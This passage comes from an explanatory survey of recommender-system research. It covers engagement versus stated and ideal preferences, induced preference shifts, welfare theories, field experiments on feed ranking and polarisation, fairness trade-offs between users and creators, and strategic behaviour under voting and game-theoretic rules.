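Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, so a platform that tracks only session length cannot tell them apart. If the content becomes even more moreish, the session grows to 15 items and utility is zero. Beyond that, the reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app, so engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

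Moreish content can make users better off. If raising *p* to 0.5 also raises *v* to 1.7, the user's utility rises from 5 to 6, even though they stay one item too long. A platform therefore has to know whether its moreish content helps or harms users. Even a well-intentioned non-profit would make the same mistakes if it had only engagement data.

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits do depend on it, but they show only that utility is above zero. The users with utilities of 7 and 1 would both come back. The experiments in which people with date-ordered feeds returned less often are therefore evidence that ordinary feeds are better, but not that they are close to the best a platform could do.

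### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 US users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described its tone and their reaction, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

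The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary). All these differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
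| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed overall and worse only on political tweets. It made readers happier as well as angrier. But the overall advantage is very small for a system that, according to Twitter's own tests, made people spend more time on the site.

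Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 in the study. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. People who choose deliberately may therefore choose a more one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. Favouring one's own political side may be more a considered preference than an impulse.

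A small change to the method avoided much of this problem. Participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so ties between tweets were common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and participants did not see more from their own side. The researchers, not the participants, chose this goal, but breaking ties this way overrode none of the participants' answers.

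The third feed was an exploratory analysis. It had the advantage of using each person's real answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them, which is difficult. But engagement ranking had picked about half of the available tweets, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from.

The design compares feeds at a single moment, so it can't show whether the effects on readers last, or what people would post if the platform rewarded stated preferences instead of engagement. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey).

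### Values and replies on X

People can also state general values instead of judging particular posts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about the same 19 values that the sliders use. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

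They then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the values in different sets of posts. In the table, 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promoted by the feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| They liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| They reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| They replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

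People followed accounts that shared their values, but the feed tended to promote posts that did not. Across all participants, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.15. A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's formula gave them far more weight than likes. If someone argues with a post, the system may show them more posts like it, which leads to more arguments.

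The study was observational and did not test this explanation. The data on participants' own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, which suggests only about 65 replies. A feed could also produce a negative correlation by pushing everyone towards the same values, without learning from anyone's arguments. The estimates of what this feed promotes appear to describe one pattern for all participants, with more posts about tradition, rules and security and fewer about caring.

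X has since changed its system. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that X knew angry replies were leading people to see more of the same content. He said a change in July 2026 gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight and cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

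People may also want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares about tolerance may want to read an intolerant post to answer it, and may later think the time was well spent. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet, which measures what people want to see more directly than a list of values does. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably do want a diverse feed, but said this was speculation.

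### Recommending what people would ideally read

Neither study gave people recommendations chosen to match their stated preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) did this in a randomised experiment. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, then trained models to predict both answers.

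In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and received one of the other ten as a recommendation. One group got the article that a model predicted they would actually want most, another got the one that a second model predicted they would ideally want most, and a third got a random one. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences a story about a paternity scandal. Participants said whether they would choose the recommended article over a random one, but everyone then read the recommended article. The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models picked different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

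| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got their ideal article were also willing to pay 19% more for the service. These results give platforms some reason to try recommending according to ideal preferences, although each participant saw only one recommendation in a single session. A random article did worse than either kind of recommendation on every measure, so actual preferences are still useful information.

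The experiment also shows that stated preferences depend on the question asked. Both models learned from participants' answers, but the two questions led to different articles. Participants later reported that they enjoyed one kind of article more but felt better off after the other. The question about ideals is close in meaning to the question about being better off, so part of the reported benefit may reflect people giving consistent answers.

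The method of asking also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from an interview to feeds that users specified through manual settings. Interviewed users had stronger feelings about the resulting feed, both for and against it.

### When recommendations change preferences

So far we have treated people's preferences as something the system discovers, but recommendations also change what people like. Suppose a user values a cookery video at 6 and a gossip video at 4, but would value gossip at 8 after watching enough of it. A system that optimizes only for the next click will show cookery. A system that plans months ahead may show gossip, because its measure of success will eventually rise from 6 to 8. By the user's original preferences, each gossip video is still worth only 4.

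Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that systems trained for long-term engagement have an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. They propose comparing the user's new preferences with a baseline of "safe" ones. For each item the user picks, the system calculates

value under the new preferences − value under the safe preferences

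and adds up the differences. With the original preferences as the baseline, each gossip video in the example adds 8 − 4 = 4. Carroll and colleagues consider this baseline crude, because tastes also change without any help from a recommender. They therefore suggest using the preferences a person would develop with a random feed. If the user would have come to value gossip at 5 anyway, each video adds only 3. The system can subtract this amount from its score, so that it gains less from changing people's tastes.

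In their simulations, a system trained for long-term engagement pushed all users' tastes towards the same point. A system that planned only one step ahead did this less. On their measure, the long-term system was 35% worse than the one-step system, which was 40% worse than a system with the penalty.

Preference change is a particular problem for social choice because aggregation rules take preferences as given. If a system makes all users like the same things, their conflicts disappear and total utility may rise, but the system has changed the users instead of serving them. The long-run matching method that protects small creators avoids the issue by assuming tastes stay fixed. Asking users what they want does not solve the problem either, since their answers can change with their tastes. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders can influence who people are as well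 as what they do.

Nobody had measured how much harmful preference change occurs on real platforms when Carroll and colleagues wrote. Later experiments on political attitudes suggest that short exposure to recommender systems has little effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments with YouTube recommendations, one on gun policy and two on the minimum wage. Milli and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking on polarisation within three months. But political attitudes may be harder to change than tastes in videos, and years of use may have effects that these experiments missed.

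The penalty would also apply to a person who learns to love opera through good recommendations, because they too have moved away from the baseline. To tell this change from a harmful one, a designer needs a view of what is good for people that does not come from their current preferences.

### Does satisfying preferences make people better off?

The usual justification for recommenders is that behaviour shows what people prefer, and that people are better off when they get it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this justification is defective because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. They say that most research lacks a theory of which preferences matter for welfare and relies on economic ideas that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

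The potato chip example shows why such a theory is needed. If the guest's preference is whatever made them take another chip, satisfying it can leave them worse off. If it is what they would want on reflection, the second step is more plausible, but the first fails because an empty bowl is poor evidence of that preference. A designer has to use the same meaning of "preference" in both steps. Khosrowi and Beck call for research across several fields to supply the missing theory, rather than concluding that recommenders are unjustifiable.

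Amartya Sen, the economist who proved the liberal paradox, offers one alternative. He argues that we should judge how people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are really able to do or be, whether or not they choose to do it. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design*, apply this to digital platforms. In their example, a man scrolls through his feed because he wants to see more, which an engagement metric counts as a benefit. Sgarro and Ramachandran would also ask whether he could easily find something different, whether he could move to another platform without losing his contacts, and whether scrolling is part of a life he has reason to value.

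Their criticism also covers satisfaction surveys. Someone who has got used to poor internet access may report being as satisfied as someone with a good connection, so a system that relies on reported satisfaction would overlook the disadvantage.

The approach could change what a job site recommends. Suppose two people click only on low-paid jobs near home. One of them likes working locally, and the other has never seen a better job that they could get. Their clicks are the same, and they may be equally satisfied with the site. But the second person has fewer real options, so a site designed around capabilities would show that person a wider range of jobs. Vineis and Tolomei (2026), in *From Engagement to Empowerment*, have begun to formalize the idea by matching the parts of a recommender to concepts from Sen's theory, though they acknowledge that it will be hard to put into practice.

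Using capabilities still requires aggregation. A designer has to decide which capabilities matter, how to measure them, and whether a large gain for one person outweighs small losses for others. Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to settle these questions through public deliberation, but some disagreements may remain, as with participatory design.

### The defence of welfare economics

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, defend recommenders that weigh the interests of several parties against objections of this kind. They note that such systems follow mainstream welfare economics, which equates welfare with satisfying preferences. They adopt this framework because designers already use it, and say they do not endorse it as the correct moral theory.

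They accept much of the criticism. People have "dirty" preferences, based on mistakes or temptation, as when someone who cares about their health keeps choosing sugary snacks over fruit. Preferences also depend on how a system presents the options, and recommendations can reinforce them. The "user" in the data may be several people, such as a family sharing a Netflix account. Satisfying the preferences inferred from that account may benefit no one in particular.

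Milano and colleagues reply that these problems affect all recommenders, including those that consider only the user. Removing recommenders is unrealistic, because people could not search such large catalogues alone, and any other way of presenting the options would also influence choices. They therefore recommend auditing recommenders for these effects, monitoring what kinds of preferences the systems pick up, and explaining recommendations so that people can use them for their own purposes. Like Boutilier and colleagues, they think that modelling each party's interests makes trade-offs explicit, such as those created by a shop's wish to sell more obscure products.

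This is a good argument for keeping recommenders and improving them, but it does not answer Khosrowi and Beck's question of what makes a recommendation good. An auditor who wants to flag dirty preferences has to know which ones are dirty, and the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction gives no way to tell. Milano and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They point out that, by this theory, satisfying preferences that a system has shaped is still in a person's interest if the person now genuinely holds them.

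### What better evidence could decide

Several of these disagreements are about facts that a platform could test. It could randomly assign users for a year to feeds ranked by predicted engagement, by predicted survey answers or by predicted ideals. To compare the feeds fairly, it should use outcomes that none of them optimises directly, such as which feed people choose to keep after trying each one. Assigning whole communities instead of individuals would also show how creators respond.

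Smaller tests could check particular explanations. If turning off autoplay shortened sessions while people came back just as often and regretted less of their time, that would suggest the lost viewing was impulsive. X could lower the weight on replies for a random group of users and check whether their feeds matched their values better. To measure preference change, a platform could give some users a partly random feed for several months and compare how their tastes develop with how other users' tastes do.

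Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Evidence can show that a person's impulsive and reflective choices differ, but not that the reflective ones should always take priority. Nor can it show whether a change in taste caused by a feed was good for the person. If people still want a one-sided political feed after careful thought, a platform has to decide whether to respect that wish or give weight to its effects on everyone else. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, recommending the ideal article lowered readers' enjoyment by half a point and made them feel 0.7 points better off. A larger sample would make both numbers more precise, but people could still disagree about how much enjoyment is worth giving up.

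## How much one party loses when another gains

The choice between rules matters most where interests conflict sharply. In Tomita and Yokoyama's dating simulations, for example, fairness reduced the number of matches only slightly unless people largely agreed about who was attractive. Field experiments have begun to measure how sharply interests conflict in real feeds, though they provide more evidence about users, platforms and society than about creators.

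### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings meant to improve political life. They recruited 9,386 US adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X in a desktop browser. An extension intercepted the posts that each site sent, and the researchers' server rearranged them before they appeared on screen. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. A control group kept the sites' own rankings, and everyone else got one of these on all three sites:

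- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts and comments that a classifier rates as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moves down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut across party lines, such as a prominent liberal's doubts about immigration.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Democrats and Republicans to value.
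- **Add News** inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers combined ratings on a 100-point "feeling thermometer" with questions about having friends in each party. This index fell by 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings combined (p < 0.05). The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo two and a half years of that rise. The thermometer result is less certain than the index result, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1.

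Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. People reported worse experiences on the sites, by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01), when asked whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something harmful to the world.

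The table shows each ranking's effects. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Bold figures are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** | −0.06 |
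| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 | **−0.30** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Of the five rankings, only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" significantly reduced polarisation on their own. "Add News" also had the worst effect on users' reported experience. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had no detectable effect on experience, so it comes closest to benefiting society without making users worse off. The experiment was too small to show that either ranking works better than the other three.

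### Did engagement survive?

The paper's title describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". In its headline figures, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on desktop Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so Facebook lost about 7% of their time and Reddit about 11%, while X gained about 11%. Few companies would call a 7% loss negligible, and X's gain does not compensate Facebook.

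Across the three sites, time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The total number of likes, shares and other actions did not change significantly. The claim is better supported for the two rankings that reduced polarisation, since neither detectably changed combined time. For the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4% to a gain of 3%.

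These numbers are odd in two ways. First, in every arm, the separate estimates for the three sites add up to a larger loss than the combined estimate. For Add News, they add up to a loss of 0.23 minutes, while the combined estimate is a loss of 0.03. Second, the headline figures are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they match those for the two Uprank Bridging arms almost to the last digit. A simple average of the five arms would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X. The gain on X may therefore come mainly from some of the rankings.

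So the title is too strong as a general claim. The data support the narrower claim that, at least on X, some rankings can both reduce hostility and lengthen visits. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best available combination of business and social results. If they are right, some of the apparent conflict between a platform's interests and society's comes from poor design and can be removed without a trade-off.

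The results for Diverse Approval are a warning for supporters of bridging. It uses the same principle as Community Notes, yet it had the smallest effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about a sixth. But the team used a language model to predict what each party would approve of and did not systematically check those predictions, so this was not a test of bridging based on real people's votes.

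Losses can also change over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where specialists from 15 platforms agreed that short and long experiments usually find effects in the same direction. Changes to content quality are one exception. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook saw a similar reversal over a year when it sent people only the more relevant notifications. The estimates from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are averages over the whole treatment period, which could hide a recovery in the later months.

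The effect on use is not proportional to how much of the feed changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the videos people saw. Total use rose by about 2% that week, and use at night rose by nearly 15%. According to the same paper, drastic changes, such as leaving Facebook or switching to a chronological feed, reduce use and engagement by 20–50%.

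### What other feed experiments found

William Brady and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with custom feeds on Bluesky. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third limited the reach of the small group of extreme users who post most of the toxic material.

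Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. Yet they did not post, like or share significantly more than the other groups. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady said the supposed trade-off between engagement and less divisive content "may be overstated".

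For users, this result fits Milli and colleagues' finding that people did not want the political tweets that engagement ranking chose for them. It is weaker evidence about platforms, because Brady's team built the engagement feed themselves, and a company that has tuned its ranking for years might have more engagement to lose. Bluesky's users also lean left. Prolific accounts do lose under the third feed, because it cuts their reach.

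Earlier experiments at Meta found no effect on polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one in which 23,377 users saw about a third less content from like-minded sources during the 2020 election. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. In other experiments, Meta brought back chronological feeds or removed reshared posts, with the same result.

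One explanation is that these tests changed the wrong thing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* points out that Meta showed people more content from the other side, but did not select the kind that might bring the sides together. Another explanation concerns the comparison group in the chronological-feed study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* objects that the study did not account for emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. This matters most for the study's findings on misinformation.

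Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved the other way showed no significant change in their views, as in the Meta study.

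The likely reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is turned off. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. A test that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss much of the algorithm's effect. However, people who had chosen different feeds before the study may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

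Neither switch changed affective polarisation, but X's algorithm did move opinion in one party's favour. Whether a feed harms society can thus depend on how harm is measured. A designer who adds "society" to a social welfare function has to pick the measure first, and many people will see a shift towards their own views as a benefit.

### What fairer exposure costs readers

Gauthier and colleagues' data also show how ranking moves attention between creators. News outlets supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, against 2,800 in the chronological feed. Readers may well prefer popular posts, so spreading attention more evenly could give them feeds they like less.

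In some cases, one party should lose almost nothing when another gains. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compares 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 Bluesky custom feeds. In a third of the sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts the feed had never returned before scored 0.061 lower on a scale where first place scores 1, second place ½ and so on. That is slightly more than the gap between fourth and fifth place. Media and post types did not explain the difference. Readers may care who wrote a post, but they lose little when a feed shares exposure among people who posted the same text.

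When the items differ, how much one party loses when another gains depends on how varied users' tastes are. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) analyses a system that shows each user one item, chosen with some probability. It assumes that user and creator benefit equally from a good match, and measures each item's utility as a share of what the item would get if everyone saw it. The system first makes the lowest of these shares as high as possible, then does the best it can for the worst-off user.

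In an example with two items, every user gets 0.9 from their favourite and 0.1 from the other. Each user's loss is relative to always seeing their favourite.

| Users who prefer item 1 | How often they see item 1 | Their loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 78% | 19% |
| 100% | 50% | 44% |

When users are evenly split between two items, showing everyone their favourite is also the fairest outcome for the items. If everyone prefers item 1, each showing of item 2 disappoints someone. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for any number of items and two groups of users with opposite tastes, the loss shrinks as the split becomes more even, which they call "free fairness". The result does not carry over to creators who gain from clicks that users regret, and Greenwood and colleagues expect that the loss could then be arbitrarily large.

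In a prototype that recommends new research papers, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone without a fairness rule, even when there were as many users as papers. Consistent with the theory, users lost more from fairness in groups with similar interests.

Unpopular items have to be recommended to someone, and in the worst case the algorithm gives them to new users, whose tastes are unknown, even though it is designed to protect the worst-off user. In the prototype, users with little data did get poor recommendations, but the fairness rule did not make those recommendations worse on average. A platform could check for this problem by measuring new users' losses separately, since an average over all users might hide them.

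Users also have an interest in keeping many creators on a platform. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month test on a live platform in which some users could see items from only 10% of creators and others could see items from 70%. The first group engaged less with the part of the feed that tries out new material. They finished fewer items, although brief views barely changed. Mladenov and colleagues' long-run matching method assumes that users are worse off when creators disappear, and this result supports that assumption. It does not show that users would miss any particular creator, or that a platform has to divide exposure equally to keep enough creators.

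### A trial still without results

Most evidence on exposure comes from simulations and stored data, in which today's ranking cannot affect tomorrow's. In a live feed, a post that gets early likes rises, so more people see and like it. *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney et al., 2026) describes a registered trial of this process in Trending News, a Bluesky feed run by the company Graze.

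The current rule ranks posts by their number of interactions, so a post with 50 likes from 1,000 showings would rank above one with 8 likes from 100, although readers like the second more often (8% against 5%). The trial compares this rule with two that divide interactions by showings. The two new rules also pull the rates of posts with few showings towards the average, one lightly and one heavily, so that a single lucky like does not send a post to the top.

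Each ranking rule runs in three "parallel worlds" of about 1,000 users, and likes in one world do not affect the ranking in another. If a post becomes popular in one world but not in another under the same rule, the difference is largely due to luck. The researchers will measure how concentrated exposure is among good posts, how much it varies between worlds, and whether readers engage less.

Their central hypothesis is that rules which spread attention more evenly may also make success less predictable. If so, creators would face a trade-off among themselves between a more equal share of attention and a more reliable one. The run was due to end on 23 September 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

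### What a platform-wide test would show

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. It also changed only what participants saw, while their friends kept posting and sharing under the old rankings. Less polarised people share less polarising material, so the effects could compound if everyone had the new rankings. Journalists and politicians might also write differently if constructive posts travelled further, but they had no reason to do so for a few thousand readers spread across the country.

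These are good reasons to expect a different effect, but not all of them guarantee a larger one. Creators could learn the style that the classifier rewards without becoming any less hostile. The platform's loss could also change. The experiment changed all three sites' feeds together, so some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook. If Facebook alone changed its ranking, its users could move to rivals that hadn't changed theirs, and it might lose more than 7%. The extension also left advertisements in place and did not measure income. A platform could measure directly whether it earns less from calmer visits.

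A test that splits only the users would still miss effects on creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a test at Kwai, a video app with over 10 million creators, that split creators as well as users. Kwai was testing a change that reserved 2% of exposures for recommendations made on creators' behalf. Even with this split, creators became more active so slowly that a single experiment could hardly detect it. Splitting creators also leaves less content available to each viewer, which *The Price of Isolation* found lowers engagement by itself.

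Switching whole countries or language communities at different times would avoid this problem, since most readers and creators in each would be under the same ranking. But there are few such units, and an election or a war in one of them could swamp the effect.

Members of Stray's team are already taking a smaller step by building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let Bluesky users choose feeds of this kind. It will bring the rankings to phones and keep them running for longer than six months. But people will opt in, so the feeds will reach those who already want them, and creators will have a reason to adapt only if enough readers sign up.

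## Whether the rules survive strategic creators and raters

Most of the rules described so far take people's ratings, answers and posts as given. But people can change all of these to get a result they prefer, which is called strategic behaviour. A rule that looks fair when everyone is sincere may work badly once people adapt to it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The invented vote on a food delivery gives a simple example. Charity A beat C by three points under the Borda count. The volunteers, who held 19 of the 100 votes, preferred C to A and A to B. Suppose they all claim to like A least:

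| Volunteers' ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: C, A, B | 111 | 81 | 108 |
| Strategic: C, B, A | 92 | 100 | 108 |

C, their real favourite, now wins.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond the Borda count. Their theorem covers any rule that uses voters' rankings to pick one winner without using chance, accepts every possible set of rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Any such rule either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting.

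Recommenders meet some of these assumptions but not others. Collecting ratings or clicks instead of rankings does not avoid the problem, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any kind of ballot. But the theorem assumes a single winner for everyone, which personal feeds don't have. If a feed depended only on its own user's answers, that user would be a dictator in the theorem's sense, but would harm no one and have no reason to lie. The incentive to lie returns when the system pools many users' data, or when one decision applies to everyone, as with a food delivery.

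The theorem also assumes that people can have any preferences. When preferences are single-peaked, as with the volume of music in a room, the system can play the median of the volumes people ask for. Someone who wants it louder than the median gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median stays where it is. Following one randomly chosen person's ranking also gives nobody a reason to lie, though it sometimes picks an option that almost everyone dislikes.

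Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that misreporting is sometimes advantageous. In the food project, each participant's model voted on every donation, so a participant would have struggled to design a lie that helped with one delivery without causing trouble in others.

### When creators keep switching

The theorem treats the options as fixed, but creators can change what they offer. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) notes that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment system.

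Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, model competition among creators as a game. Each creator offers one item, the system decides what to show each user, and creators earn one unit each time their item is shown. An outcome is stable, or a pure Nash equilibrium, if no creator could earn more by switching to another item while the others keep theirs.

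Showing each user the best match can leave no stable outcome. Here is a version of their example with invented numbers, in which two creators can each make any of three films:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Comedy | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Thriller | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

If one creator makes the drama and the other makes the comedy, the comedy wins users 1 and 3. The first creator would then do better with the thriller, which users 1 and 2 prefer to the comedy. But the drama beats the thriller, so the second creator would switch to the drama. This is Condorcet's cycle again, and the creators would keep switching.

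Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no rule can guarantee a stable outcome if it always shows something and also meets four fairness conditions:

- It never shows a user an item that is worth nothing to them.
- Items that a user values equally have the same chance.
- The chances for one user do not depend on which other users are present.
- A user's best match has a higher chance than any item the user likes less.

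In their solution, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each user and finds the items whose value to that user is at least that high. It shows one of these at random, or nothing if there are none. Each creator's chance of being shown then equals their *Shapley value*, a standard measure of a fair share. This is how much the creator improves the best item available to the user by joining the platform, averaged over all possible orders in which creators could join one at a time.

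In another of their examples, creator 1 can offer item *a* or item *b*, and creator 2 has only item *c*:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Creator 1's expected showings, best match | Creator 1's expected showings, Shapley rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item *a* | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Item *b* | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Item *c* | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – | – |

Under best-match ranking, creator 1 offers item *a*, which narrowly beats *c* for users 2 and 3. The users get a total value of 2.0, although they could have had 2.6 with item *b*. Under the Shapley rule, creator 1 gains little from a narrow win, so it offers *b* instead. The users' total is then 2.145, even though the system sometimes shows them a second-best item or nothing.

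The Shapley rule always has a stable outcome. Whenever a creator gains by switching items, a single score shared by all creators rises by the same amount. There are only finitely many combinations of items, so the score can't keep rising and the switching must eventually stop.

The Shapley rule sometimes shows users nothing, which limits where it is useful. If the best item is worth 0.3 to a user, that user sees a blank 70% of the time. This suits advertisements in a navigation app, one of the uses Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz have in mind, better than a video feed. Stability also doesn't protect users in general. If a blank is worth nothing to them, users can lose almost all of the value they could have had because of competition between creators, as they can under best-match ranking. If users would most like to see no item at all, as with advertisements, they get at least a quarter of the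 best possible total under the Shapley rule, while best-match ranking has no such guarantee.

### How exposure rules reward effort

Creators also decide how hard to work, and rules for dividing attention reward effort differently. In the earlier example with 1,000 impressions, users clicked on creator A's work 10% of the time and on B's 5% of the time. The table shows how many clicks B would get after improving:

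| B's click rate | Utilitarian sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 25 | 33 |
| 9% | 0 | 45 | 47 |
| 11% | 110 | 55 | 52 |

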